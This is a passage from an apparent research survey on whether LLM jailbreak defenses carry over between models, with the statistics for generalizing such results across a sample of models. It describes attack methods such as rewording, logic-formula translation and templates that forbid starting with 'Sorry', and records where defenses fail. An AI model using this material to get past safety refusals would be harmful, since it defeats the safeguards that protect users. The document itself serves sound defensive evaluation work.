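The string carried over very well against the rewording attack. The result on Llama-2-7B alone would have been almost worthless, because that model could improve by only four percentage points. The string helped Vicuna much less against handwritten jailbreaks, even though the search had included such jailbreaks. The fall from 79% to 70% could be chance, given that the test used 100 requests.

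The string was also less effective on a second benchmark, which had a wider range of harmful requests and four kinds of attack that the search had not used. Averaged over six attacks, the attack success rate fell by 67% on Llama-2-7B, 38% on Vicuna, 32% on GPT-3.5 and 18% on GPT-4. The string was tuned on Llama-2-7B, so the largest proportional drop was where one would expect it if the string loses part of its effect on other models. Vicuna had the largest drop in percentage points because its success rate started at 48%.

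### One refusal example on 82 models

Helm and colleagues studied copying on a much larger scale, with 82 models from 24 providers. They wanted to know whether a defense carries over better between models that behave alike.

To measure how alike two models are, they sent both the same prompts. An embedding program turned each answer into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. If a_j and b_j are the lists for the two models' answers to prompt j, and there are m prompts, the distance between the models is

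D(a, b) = √( (1/m) Σ_j ‖a_j − b_j‖² )

The distance between two models is a kind of average difference between their answers. The team also used these distances to draw simplified maps, in which each model is a point and models that answer alike are close together. The method needs only the models' answers, so it works on commercial models whose weights are secret.

The defense was again a single example refusal placed before every prompt. The team collected 220 such examples, mostly from models on which attacks rarely succeeded. They picked 23 "development models" and tested all 220 examples on each, using 99 attacks. For each development model, they kept the example with which the fewest attacks succeeded. Several models had the same best example, so the team ended up with 17 different examples.

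Next, they copied each development model's example to 30 randomly chosen models and tested it with 550 attacks. The main analysis covers the 51 target models that received examples from at least three development models.

The benefit fell with distance. The team sorted the pairs of models into ten groups by distance and averaged the benefit in each. The rank correlation between distance and benefit was −0.88 with the phrase-matching judge and −0.82 with the language-model judge. But averaging hides differences between pairs within a group, so distance predicts the result for a single pair less well than these figures suggest. The correlation also depends on how distance is measured. When the team measured it on a two-dimensional map, the correlation with the phrase-matching judge was only −0.44, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with only ten groups.

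Thirty of the targets had a development model from the same provider. On these targets, copying the defense from the nearest development model lowered the attack success rate by an average of 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 when copying from one from the same provider. With the language-model judge, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points. A developer who assumes that a defense will carry over best within a product line may be wrong, though the difference here was about one to four points.

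Copying from the same provider was no better than copying from a random development model. With the phrase-matching judge, neither clearly beat untuned refusal examples picked at random. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a refusal example at all.

Matching models looks even less important in a further comparison. On the 15 targets that received every development model's example, choosing the nearest model's example lowered the success rate by 27.6 points, while giving every target the single best example would have lowered it by 28.2. With the language-model judge, both reductions were 15.0 points. Helm and colleagues conclude that the quality of the examples limits the defense more than the choice of development model does. However, they could identify the best example only after trying it on many models, so someone with a single development model would not have known which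 it was.

On the same 15 targets, copying from three well-chosen development models gave 93% of the benefit of copying from the nearest of all 23 with one judge, and 99% with the other. The team didn't tune an example separately for each target, so the experiment doesn't show how much copying loses compared with retuning.

It also covers only one type of defense, tested with fixed attacks that were not adapted to that defense. The defense's over-refusal roughly cancels its benefit, and was no lower when the example came from the nearest model.

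### Two models and twenty prompts

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, seem to have found a defense that helps one model and harms another. The defense has the model reword each prompt before answering it, to remove any disguise around a harmful request. On Llama-3.1-8B it cut the attack success rate from 45% to 5%, but on Mistral-7B the rate rose from 50% to 60%.

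Each rate comes from only 20 prompts, so the increase on Mistral is from 10 successes to 12. If the two rounds are treated as separate samples, the margin of error on this 10-point increase is about 31 points either way, so rewording could easily have made Mistral safer.

The difference between the models is harder to dismiss, because the choice of prompts alone would seldom produce one so large. A fall of 40 points on one model and a rise of 10 on the other make a gap of 50 points, with a standard error of about 20.

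An error in the judge could account for much of the gap between the models. The judge looked for refusal phrases, but its list had only straight apostrophes, so it counted a refusal with a curly apostrophe in "can't" as a successful attack. In the paper's main experiment, at least 49 of the 102 successes recorded against Llama-3.1-8B were refusals of this kind, and Niloy and Rahaman report none for Mistral. If four of Llama's nine recorded successes in the defense test were also such refusals, rewording lowered the attack success rate on Llama by only 20 points, from 25% to 5%. The gap would then be 30 points with a standard error of 19, which could be due to chance.

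The defense also wasn't quite the same on both models, because each model reworded its own prompts. Mistral may have been worse at rewording rather than worse at refusing the reworded prompts. Having one model reword the prompts for both would distinguish these explanations. Rewording was also one of four defenses tested, and the more defenses a team compares, the more likely it is that one will show a large difference by chance. The other three had similar effects on both models. A safety reminder in the system prompt, for example, lowered the rate by 40 points on each.

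Niloy and Rahaman acknowledge most of these problems and call the result a "directional signal". They recommend testing a defense on the model it will protect, which is good advice even if this difference turns out not to be real.

The results of Zhou and colleagues, who tested rewording for comparison with their own defense, already contained better evidence that how well it works depends on the model. Against handwritten jailbreaks, rewording cut the success rate from 79% to 15% on Vicuna but only from 58% to 47% on Qwen. These reductions of 64 and 11 points differ by 53 points, with a standard error of about 9 given 100 requests per model.

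### Defenses that change rank or direction

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the clearest reversals in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*. They tested 11 defenses on six open models, using plain harmful questions, not jailbreaks, and measured the share that each model answered. The table shows five of the defenses. The paper reports 250 questions, though the percentages fit 200 better. With 200 questions, differences of more than about 9 percentage points are unlikely to be due to chance.

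| Defense | DeepSeek | Gemma | Llama | Mistral | Phi | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 28.0% | 31.5% | 15.0% |
| PriorityGoal: added safety instructions | 7.5% | 11.5% | 25.6% | 10.6% | 7.5% | 18.6% |
| Intention Analysis: the model first works out what the user wants | 11.6% | 15.0% | 2.0% | 14.0% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Self-Defend: the model first checks the request for harm | 8.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
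| Self-Paraphrase: the model rewords the request | 24.1% | 21.0% | 31.5% | 31.2% | 30.2% | 19.1% |
| Retokenization: the prompt is split into different tokens | 33.2% | 13.5% | 16.5% | 25.5% | 18.6% | 18.5% |

PriorityGoal was the best of the 11 defenses on DeepSeek and one of the worst on Llama, where it more than tripled the share of harmful questions answered. It produced a gain of 24 points on Phi and a loss of 18 on Llama, so a team that tested it on only one of those two models would have reported a result that was accurate for that model but not for the other.

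The paper's tests of ordinary ability suggest why PriorityGoal reduced harmful answers on only one of the three models. With PriorityGoal, Llama's score on a set of math problems fell from 81% to 8% and Qwen's from 80% to 2%, while Mistral's fell only from 55% to 48%. Llama and Qwen also answered more harmful questions, while Mistral answered fewer. Perhaps the added instructions confused Llama and Qwen in general, weakening their refusals as well as their math. With three models this is only a guess, but tests of ordinary ability can help explain why a defense fails unexpectedly.

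Self-Defend reduced harmful answers on all six models, but its effect on harmless questions differed greatly between models. On harmless questions that contain sensitive words, the rate of outright refusal rose from 4.8% to 17.2% on Llama and from 0.4% to 80.8% on Mistral. An operator who relied on the Llama results when deploying Self-Defend on Mistral would have expected a usable system and gotten one that refuses most such questions.

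Rewording made Llama-3.1-8B answer many more harmful questions here, the opposite of what Niloy and Rahaman found on the same model. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because rewording can remove a jailbreak's disguise but may only make a plain harmful question sound milder. A defense can therefore appear to help in one study and hurt in another because the attacks differ, even if the model is the same.

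Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, varied the model, the attack and the language. They gave six models the same self-verification prompt, adapted from a method in which a model labels its own answers as harmful or harmless. One attack translated each harmful request into a formula of formal logic. The other used a template, tuned on GPT-4o, with rules such as never starting an answer with "Sorry". The paper reports the defense's effect as a percentage of the starting rate. The English results below are converted back into shares of 200 harmful requests.

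| Model | Logic attack, without → with the defense | Template attack, without → with the defense |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.0% → 20.0% | 15.0% → 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.0% → 67.0% | 99.0% → 97.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.5% → 60.0% | 99.5% → 94.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.0% → 71.5% | 94.5% → 90.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.5% → 53.5% | 47.5% → 84.5% |

The prompt worked well on GPT-4o, made little difference to the smaller open models and made the 70-billion-parameter Llama model much more vulnerable to the template attack. This last result is unlikely to be chance, because the rate also rose on a second collection of 520 requests, from 54% to 80%. But the prompt helped the same model against the logic attack and against the template attack in Spanish, where the rate fell from 23.5% to 16.5%, so it would be too broad to say that the prompt either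 works or fails on Llama 70B.

Relative changes can mislead when the starting rate is tiny. The largest deterioration in the paper is −1,500%, for Qwen2.5 7B on plain English requests, where the number of harmful answers rose from 3 to about 48 out of 520. That is an increase of 9 percentage points, much smaller than the 37-point rise for the large Llama model.

### Architecture and adversarial training

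Adversarial training has to be repeated for every network, so the evidence from image classifiers is about retuning its settings. The largest recent comparison, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), further trained 40 pretrained image networks using two forms of adversarial training, three training procedures and six image collections. It tuned the settings separately for each of the 1,440 combinations.

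One form of adversarial training was the standard one. The other, called TRADES, also penalizes the network for making different predictions on the original image and the attacked one. TRADES did better overall. Its advantage was clear in convolutional networks, which scan an image with small local filters, and in hybrids that combine such filters with attention layers, but the two forms did about equally well in purely attention-based networks. The advantage also grew with the size of the network. Researchers who compared the two forms on a single purely attention-based network would probably have found no difference, and that result would not have held for most of the other networks.

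The amount of training affected the ranking too. Some of the 40 networks had been adversarially trained during pretraining. These networks took the top three places when the team trained all the weights for only five passes through the data, or trained only the final layer. When it trained all the weights for 50 passes, the best of them ranked ninth.

These rankings combine accuracy on unchanged images, on images altered by three kinds of attack, and on images with everyday distortions such as blur, so they don't measure robustness to attacks alone. The study also compares the two defenses only with each other, not with an undefended version of each network, so it can't show how Δ varies with architecture.

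Studies have reported conflicting effects of network size. *Exploring the Relationship between Architecture and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) compared 20 adversarially trained architectures under matching settings and found that size made comparatively little difference. The 2025 study found that larger networks did consistently better. *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (2024) noted that extra parameters had helped in some studies and hurt in others. It suggested that the amount of computation a network performs also matters, which would explain the contradiction.

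The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to a network's robustness. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) tested 6,466 small network designs and found that designs with the same number of parameters ranged from 20% to 41% in average accuracy under attack. This result concerns how robust the networks were, not how much a defense improved their robustness.

Comparisons between convolutional networks and transformers, the main attention-based design, have also depended on how the models were trained. According to *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), a 2021 study found that transformers were not inherently more robust when researchers trained both types the same way. A 2024 study then made transformers more robust than convolutional networks by changing how it trained them. Using identical settings for every architecture can make a comparison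 unfair, because the settings may suit one architecture better than another. The 2025 study avoided much of this problem by tuning the settings for each combination.

### Why the effects differ

The simplest explanation for a defense helping one model more than another is that the models were not equally vulnerable to begin with. A defense can't lower an attack success rate by more than the rate it starts from. In *AnchorRep* (2026), a defense cut the success rate of one kind of attack on Mistral-7B from 51.3% to 1.8%. On Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B, the same kind of attack succeeded less than 1% of the time with no defense, so the defense could not have lowered that rate by even one percentage point.

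For the same reason, a low vulnerability rate after hardening isn't evidence that the defense caused it. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) found that models protected by a safety system prompt ranged from nearly 0% vulnerable to about 39%. DeepSeek-R1 1.5B was among the safest and Llama 3.2 3B was the most vulnerable. But the two models had already differed in an earlier round without defenses, when 1 of 55 completed jailbreaks succeeded against DeepSeek and 36 of 52 succeeded against Llama. The team used harder prompts in the second round, so the difference between rounds doesn't measure the defense's effect on either model.

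Atil and colleagues tested this explanation. Across their results, the starting rate had a correlation of 0.40 with the improvement in percentage points, so it accounted for about 16% of the variation in improvement. Part of that correlation arises because the starting rate is used to calculate the improvement. The starting rate also can't explain why a defense would make a model worse.

In Zhang and colleagues' results, the effect of PriorityGoal follows much more closely the rate at which each model answered harmful questions without a defense. Phi, which had the highest rate, improved the most, and Llama, which had the lowest, worsened the most. The added instructions may have partly replaced each model's existing tendency to refuse instead of strengthening it. That would help a model with a weak tendency and harm one with a strong tendency, but the paper did not test this.

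Another explanation is that some defenses only strengthen refusal training that the model already has. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is why their string did so little against handwritten jailbreaks on Vicuna, an older model without much safety training. They didn't test this, and it can't be the whole explanation, because the same string cut the rewording attack on Vicuna from 82% to 16%. A direct test would compare the string's effect on two versions of one base model, one with safety training and one without.

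Model capacity is the third common explanation. Atil and colleagues presume that their self-verification prompt worked better on stronger models because those models follow instructions better. GPT-4o fits this explanation, but the prompt made the large Llama model far more vulnerable to one attack, and the paper didn't measure whether instruction-following predicts the benefit. Zhang and colleagues measured instruction-following on three of their models. Llama scored 75% and Mistral 51%, yet PriorityGoal helped Mistral and harmed Llama. These two models are also nearly the same size. For image classifiers, the 2025 study tested size and found that it affected which form of adversarial training worked better, but larger networks also tended to have different designs.

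The similarity of behavior that Helm and colleagues tested predicts the benefit but does not explain it. Most of the prompts they used to measure the distance between models were attacks, and two models that refuse the same attacks will give similar answers. Distance may therefore partly measure a difference in starting vulnerability. Comparing pairs of models with equal starting vulnerability but different distances would help separate the effect of distance from that of vulnerability.

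Models from different developers differ in data, design, size and safety training all at once. They also come from different pretraining runs, and that difference alone changes which jailbreaks work. Comparing these models can therefore show that a defense's effect varies, but finding the cause requires models that differ in only one of these ways.

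## The statistics of generalizing from a sample of models

If a defense's effect varies between models, an evaluator can learn its average effect only by testing several of them. Statisticians treat the tested models as a sample of a larger class, just as the test prompts are a sample of the possible attacks.

### Two sources of error

Suppose a defense lowers the attack success rate by μ on average over a large class of models. On model i, its true effect is μ + b_i, where b_i is the difference between the effect on that model and the average effect. The variance of b_i across the class is the between-model variance, τ².

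The evaluator can't observe the true effect exactly, because the n test prompts are only some of the attacks that the threat model allows. If the result for a single prompt has variance σ², the average over n prompts has variance σ²/n. With e_i for this sampling error, the measured effect is

D_i = μ + b_i + e_i

Because b_i and e_i are independent, their variances add, so D_i has variance τ² + σ²/n. Averaging over k independently chosen models divides that by k:

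variance of the average = τ²/k + σ²/(kn)

Only the second term contains n. With one model, the first term is τ² whether the evaluator uses fifty prompts or a million, because all the prompts share the same b_i. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) splits the variance of a language model's scores in the same way, into differences between languages and differences between repeated measurements in one language.

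Neither term includes the error from using too weak an attack, which can bias the results for all the models in the same direction.

### One model or eight

In the earlier example, an evaluator tried 400 prompts on a model before and after hardening, and the attack success rate fell by 30 points. The attack stopped working for 130 prompts, started working for 10 and had the same result for 260. Scoring these changes as 1, −1 and 0 gives a variance of 0.35 − 0.30² = 0.26, so σ is about 51 points. Dividing by √400 gives the standard error of 2.5 points found earlier with McNemar's table.

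Now suppose τ is 15 points, which is about the standard deviation of PriorityGoal's effects on the six models that Zhang and colleagues tested. The table shows what the evaluator gets by dividing the same 400 prompts among different numbers of models, assuming σ is the same for each model.

| Design | Standard error for each tested model's own effect | Standard error for the average over the class |
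|---|---|---|
| 1 model, 400 prompts | 2.5 points | 15.2 points |
| 2 models, 200 prompts each | 3.6 | 10.9 |
| 4 models, 100 prompts each | 5.1 | 7.9 |
| 8 models, 50 prompts each | 7.2 | 5.9 |
| 20 models, 20 prompts each | 11.4 | 4.2 |

The better design depends on the question. A company about to release one model should use all 400 prompts on it. Someone who wants to know how well the defense works in general would do much better with eight models, even though the error for each is three times larger. Using 40,000 prompts on one model would cut the error for that model to a quarter of a point, but the error for the average across models would still be 15 points.

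An evaluator with one model also cannot discover that τ is 15. A single result has no spread, so ordinary software would report a standard error of 2.5 points without warning that it applies only to the model tested. With eight models, the evaluator doesn't need to know τ in advance, because the standard deviation of the eight measured effects includes both kinds of error. Dividing it by √8 gives the standard error of the average.

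In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) therefore recommends choosing the unit of analysis in advance and planning the sample size by the number of independent units, not the number of responses. As *From Prompts to Constructs* describes, a typical mistake is to analyze 1,000 responses from one model as if they came from 1,000 participants, which makes the confidence intervals much too narrow.

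The calculation also assumes that each model gets its own random set of prompts. Evaluators usually send the same prompts to every model, which makes the models easier to compare. But if the defense stops certain prompts on nearly every model, the luck of choosing those prompts affects all the results together, and adding models doesn't average it out. If half of σ² is shared in this way, the variance becomes

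τ²/k + σ²/(2n) + σ²/(2kn)

With eight models tested on the same 50 prompts, the standard error of the average is 7.6 points instead of 5.9.

Shared difficulty can be large in other kinds of tests. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 14 or 15 models make rough numerical estimates on four sets of questions. The correlation between models' errors on the same questions ranged from 0.41 to 0.83. The correlation may be lower for defenses, because a defense's effect is the difference between two results on the same prompt, and subtracting one from the other removes some of the shared difficulty. Evaluators can avoid the problem by giving each model different prompts, or reduce it by using many more.

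### Predicting the effect on a new model

A confidence interval for the average doesn't tell a developer how much one new model will gain. That takes a prediction interval, which also allows for the new model's own difference from the average. The variance of the prediction error is

τ² + τ²/k + σ²/(kn)

With eight models and 50 prompts each, this is 225 + 28.1 + 6.5 ≈ 260, so the standard error is about 16.1 points. Because the evaluator has to estimate the variation from only eight results, the interval uses a t distribution with 7 degrees of freedom and extends 2.36 standard errors either way. If the measured average is 30 points and the results vary as much as expected, the two 95% intervals are:

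- for the average effect, 30 ± 14 points, or from 16 to 44
- for the effect on a new model, 30 ± 38 points, or from −8 to 68

The average benefit is clearly positive, but under the same assumptions, the defense would fail to help a new model about 5% of the time.

Testing more models narrows the prediction interval only a little. Even if the evaluator knew μ and τ exactly, the interval would still be 30 ± 29 points, because the models themselves differ. To make better predictions, the evaluator would have to find out why they differ.

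Among the results in earlier sections, PriorityGoal's average benefit over six models was 5 points, but the prediction interval for a seventh runs from about −38 to 48, so the average is almost useless for predicting the benefit for any one model. Anthropic's improved browser safeguards had an average benefit of 10 points over four Claude models, and the prediction interval for another Claude model runs from about 1 to 19. This interval is fairly narrow despite the small sample because the four effects were similar.

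These intervals assume that the effects are normally distributed, which is only roughly true. For example, a defense can't lower the success rate by 68 points on a model that attackers break only 40% of the time. An analysis on a log-odds scale would avoid such impossible values because it keeps rates between 0% and 100%.

### When every tested model benefits

A researcher may care only about whether the defense helps each model by some useful amount. If it does so on all k models tested, the natural question is how many other models it could still fail on. Let p be the share of models in the class on which it fails. The chance of k successes in a row is (1 − p)^k. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

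p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

A defense that succeeds on all five models tested could still fail on up to 45% of similar models, at 95% confidence. That upper bound falls to 14% after 20 successes with no failures, and to 5% after 59. Self-Defend helped all six models that Zhang and colleagues tested, but it could still fail on up to 39% of similar ones.

This bound is a worst case, not a best estimate. For eight models that all benefit, it is 31%, while the calculation from the size of the effects, which assumed a normal distribution, gave about a 5% chance of failure in the running example. The difference comes from that assumption. Failures look rare if the effects are spread evenly around an average of 30 points, but eight results can't rule out an unusual type of model, missing from the sample, on which the defense fails completely.

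### Models from the same family

All these formulas assume that the models' differences from the average are independent. Models in one family share data, design or weights, so a defense that works unusually well on one will probably work well on the others.

Suppose the effects on two models from the same family have a correlation of ρ, and models from different families are unrelated. Then a part of the variance, ρτ², belongs to whole families, and the rest, (1 − ρ)τ², is variation within them. If the evaluator tests g families with m models each, the family part averages out over only g values, while the rest averages out over all k = gm models:

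ρτ²/g + (1 − ρ)τ²/k = (τ²/k) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is called the design effect in survey statistics. Dividing the number of models by it gives the effective number of models, which is the number of independent models that would estimate the average equally well.

With two families of four models and a correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 2.8. The eight models give about as much information as 2.9 independent ones, and the standard error of the average rises from 5.9 to 9.2 points. Adding more models from the same two families cannot raise the effective number of models above 2/0.6, or about 3.3. Adding a third family of four would raise it to 4.3.

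This calculation assumes that the evaluator knows ρ and τ. With two families, the data contain only one comparison between them, so a 95% interval based on that comparison would extend 12.7 standard errors either way. Lin recommends special corrections or sensitivity analyses when a study has few groups of related observations. Here, the evaluator could repeat the calculation with other plausible correlations, which gives an effective number of 4.2 if ρ is 0.3 and 2.2 if ρ is 0.9.

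Prediction error also depends on whether the new model belongs to a family already tested. In the same example, the average of the four tested models in one family predicts the effect on a fifth member with a typical error of about 11 points. For a model from a new family, the typical error is about 18 points.

Several studies have calculated effective numbers for language models that answer or judge the same questions:

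- *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models used as judges, which made them worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.
- In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that classified software packages were worth about 1.6.
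- *Hidden Clones* (2026) examined 17 models that answer questions about images. By a different method, it found that they were worth about 2.9. Their results had a correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between families.

The evidence on how much families matter is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more of the same errors if they came from the same developer or used the same base architecture. But *Shared Item-Level Error* found no clear difference between models of the same family and other models.

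None of these figures can serve as ρ in the formula for defenses. They measure whether models fail on the same questions, which happens mainly because some questions are hard for all models. To estimate ρ, researchers would need to measure a defense's effect on several models from each of many families. The value of 0.6 is therefore only an illustration.

### Pairs of models

Some studies test pairs of models, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of models. Four models make six pairs, and 38 make 703.

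Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested whether a pair of classifiers that flag harmful prompts is better at revealing attacks when the two have different types of architecture. An attacker can search for a string of tokens that makes one classifier rate a harmful prompt as safe. A second classifier that the attacker didn't target may still rate it as harmful, and the disagreement can reveal the attack.

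The four classifiers form six pairs, and the type of architecture made no clear difference to how much the classifiers in a pair disagreed (p = 0.070). But Leong warns that the pairs "are not six independent replications", because they reuse the same models and prompts, and that the result doesn't show that architecture is irrelevant.

The published statistics match a test on 294 separate scores, from six pairs and 49 prompts, which makes the sample look much larger than four models. Even the six pairs are less informative than their number suggests, because all the attacks targeted the same classifier, and in the three pairs without it, they caused no more disagreement than random tokens did. Only one of the other three pairs joined two classifiers with the same type of architecture, so the comparison depends heavily on that pair.

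Researchers with more models can separate the effects of single models from those of particular pairs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) did this for 703 pairs by estimating each model's typical result with all the others, subtracting those estimates and analyzing what was left. The effects of single models accounted for about 59% of the variation in its main measure of how differently two models respond.

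Studies that copy defenses between models need similar care. Helm and colleagues' 690 copying results, for instance, came from only 17 different refusal examples.

### Fixed and random effects

Models are a fixed effect if the conclusion concerns only the ones tested, and a random effect if they represent a larger class. In the running example, the average over the eight models is 30 points either way, but its standard error is 2.5 points for a conclusion about those eight and 5.9 points for a conclusion about the class. Both are correct, but an evaluator who uses the smaller one to support a method claim makes the estimate look more than twice as precise as it is.

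Psychologists have long known of a similar mistake. As *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) recounts, Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. Researchers make it when they test people on particular words or sentences and then draw conclusions about language in general without allowing for their choice of material.

The NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to test questions. It defines benchmark accuracy as a model's performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as its performance on all similar questions. In tests of 22 commercial models on three benchmarks, the intervals for benchmark accuracy were narrower than those for generalized accuracy, which also account for the choice of questions. Two models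 can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Generalized accuracy still describes one named model at a time. For a defense, the equivalent is the effect on one model over all the attacks in the threat model, which is what a deployment claim requires. A method claim also has to generalize over models.

Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression that can combine fixed and random effects and works for yes-or-no outcomes. These gave narrower intervals than simple averages and can also show where variation comes from, but they require more assumptions about the data. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, describes two tasks on which a set of models scored about 83% on average. On one task, the models' results varied more between questions than on the other, but varied less when they answered the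 same question again. This kind of analysis could distinguish a defense that lowers the attack success rate by 30 points on every model from one that lowers it by 60 points on half the models and has no effect on the rest.

Treating models as fixed is right when the question is which of several named models is best. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) analyzes such comparisons with models as fixed effects and questions as random effects. The main danger is that testing many pairs of models raises the chance of finding a false difference. In a simulation with four equally good models, testing all six pairs produced at least one false difference 19% of the time. With six real models and 1,497 questions, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly, but only 3 did after correction for the number of comparisons.

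The same danger arises when an evaluator looks through the tested models for ones that a defense harmed. If the defense harmed none of eight models, separate tests of each model with a 5% error rate would still show at least one false effect about 34% of the time.

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, analyzed one set of results both ways. They tested whether six models could distinguish words a user had supplied from words the models had produced themselves. In one experiment, spreading the instructions over several turns instead of giving them all at once made the models much less likely to miscopy the user's words.

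Ranjan and colleagues treated the six models as a fixed effect in their main analysis. They then repeated the analysis with the models as "a sample from a broader population of architectures", and the main conclusions held. Differences between models accounted for 36% of the variance in copying errors and 49% in identifying the source of words. But they caution that six models are too few to estimate these shares precisely, and that their conclusions should be taken as specific to the six tested. Four of the six were also versions of Gemma 3, so the effective number of models could be even lower.

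Their second analysis allowed each model to have its own error rate but assumed that spreading out the instructions had the same effect on every model, apart from chance. Copying errors fell on five models but rose from 0% to 14.6% on the sixth. Because the analysis has no τ² for this variation in the effect, its standard error is still too small for a claim about other models. A defense evaluation could easily make the same mistake by allowing for differences in how vulnerable models are but not in how much the defense helps them.

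The remedy is to let the effect itself vary from model to model, which statisticians call a random slope. *DEPART* (2026), a study of seven models in 54 languages, used a random slope for the effect of how finely a model splits a language's words into tokens. The effect was positive in some models and negative in others, and the average across all seven was close to zero. For a defense, the random slope is b_i, with variance τ².

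The analysis can also account for model families. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) gives families and individual models separate random effects, so that results from related models aren't treated as independent. Researchers who combine published studies face a similar problem, since one study often contributes several results. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025) therefore separates variation between studies from variation within them. A review of a defense tested by many teams could do the same.

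### Whether the tested models are a sample of anything

The obvious objection to random effects is that researchers don't choose models at random. They test the models they can download or afford, and there is no agreed list of language models to draw from. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) states that "Models are not random population draws" and reports results for each model alongside the pooled results. *From Prompts to Constructs* argues that language models are like neither single participants nor a population of independent individuals. Researchers therefore have to justify their statistical assumptions instead of borrowing them from studies of people.

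The objection is correct about most studies, but it doesn't justify using the smaller fixed-effect error for a general claim. Doing so assumes that the defense works equally well on every model, which is harder to believe than that the tested models resemble a random sample. It is better to treat the random-effects error as a minimum. In the running example, 5.9 points is the error the evaluator would have with randomly chosen models, and a biased choice adds an unknown amount.

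Some classes of models can be sampled at random. A developer who repeatedly trains models with the same recipe but new random seeds gets a random sample of the models that recipe can produce, so the formulas apply directly to the variation between seeds described earlier. A company whose customers write their own system prompts can draw a random sample of the systems those customers have deployed.

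A prediction about a new model requires exchangeability, not random sampling. Exchangeability means that, before seeing the results, the evaluator has no reason to expect the new model to differ from the tested ones in a particular direction. This assumption is often reasonable for another model of the same generation and type, but less so for future models. For instance, PriorityGoal tended to do worse on models that already refused more often. If newer models refuse more reliably, its average over the six tested models will probably overstate its benefit for them.

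An evaluator who knows of such a difference can include it in the analysis, for example by estimating how the defense's effect changes with the starting attack success rate. This requires more models, because six are too few to distinguish a real trend from chance.

Researchers can avoid the objection by limiting their conclusion to the models tested. A developer with a different model would still have to guess how well the defense will work on it. The spread of the individual results would be more useful for that guess than their average.

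## Spending effort on stronger attacks or on more models

Testing a defense on more models gives a more precise average, but the average can still be badly wrong if the attack is too weak. A weak attack makes every defended model look safer than it is, so the errors don't cancel out. Adapting an attack to a defense takes time, so an evaluator with a fixed budget must often choose between attacking a few models well and attacking many with standard tools.

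### The cost of a weak attack

Suppose a team tests a defense on twenty models with a stock attack, meaning one that nobody has adapted to the defense. On average 5% of attempts succeed, with a standard deviation of 3 points between models, so the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 3.6% to 6.4%. Someone then adapts the attack to the defense on one of the twenty models and succeeds 90% of the time. The interval was correct for the stock attack, but it was about 85 points below the success rate a capable attacker can achieve on that model. Testing another 200 models with the stock attack would have narrowed the interval without showing how well an adapted attack works.

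The 90% comes from one model, so it isn't an estimate for the other nineteen. But it removes the main reason for thinking the others are safe, because the stock attack made the broken model look safe too. The adapted attack will probably work on many of the others if it exploits a flaw in the defense itself, but it may not if it depends on a peculiarity of that one model. Attacking two or three more models would help to show which.

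The better use of a budget depends on how far the stock attack falls short. Suppose the evaluator can afford stock attacks on 100 models or adapted attacks on five, and the attack success rate on defended models has a standard deviation of 15 points between models. Leaving aside the error from the choice of prompts, the standard error of the average is 1.5 points with 100 models and 6.7 with five. If the adapted attack finds nearly every weakness and the stock attack understates the average rate by B points, the typical errors are

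- √(B² + 1.5²) for the stock attack on 100 models
- 6.7 for the adapted attack on five

These are equal when B is about 6.5, so attacking five models well is better if the stock attack understates the rate by more than 6.5 points. In published comparisons, it often understates the rate by several times that much.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The usual stock attack for image classifiers is AutoAttack, which combines several gradient-based attacks with one that needs only the network's outputs. Its gradient attacks need no manual tuning, so researchers can run it the same way on many networks. RobustBench, a public benchmark of defended classifiers, measures robustness by accuracy under AutoAttack.

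AutoAttack is still the standard test of robustness in 2026. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable, and *VanillaBench* (2026) used it to compare defended classifiers with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, with the usual limit of 8/255 (about 0.031) on the change to each pixel value, the defended networks kept between 27% and 64% accuracy under attack. Defended networks that could be compared directly with an undefended version of the same architecture were 5 to 8 percentage points less accurate than that version on unaltered images.

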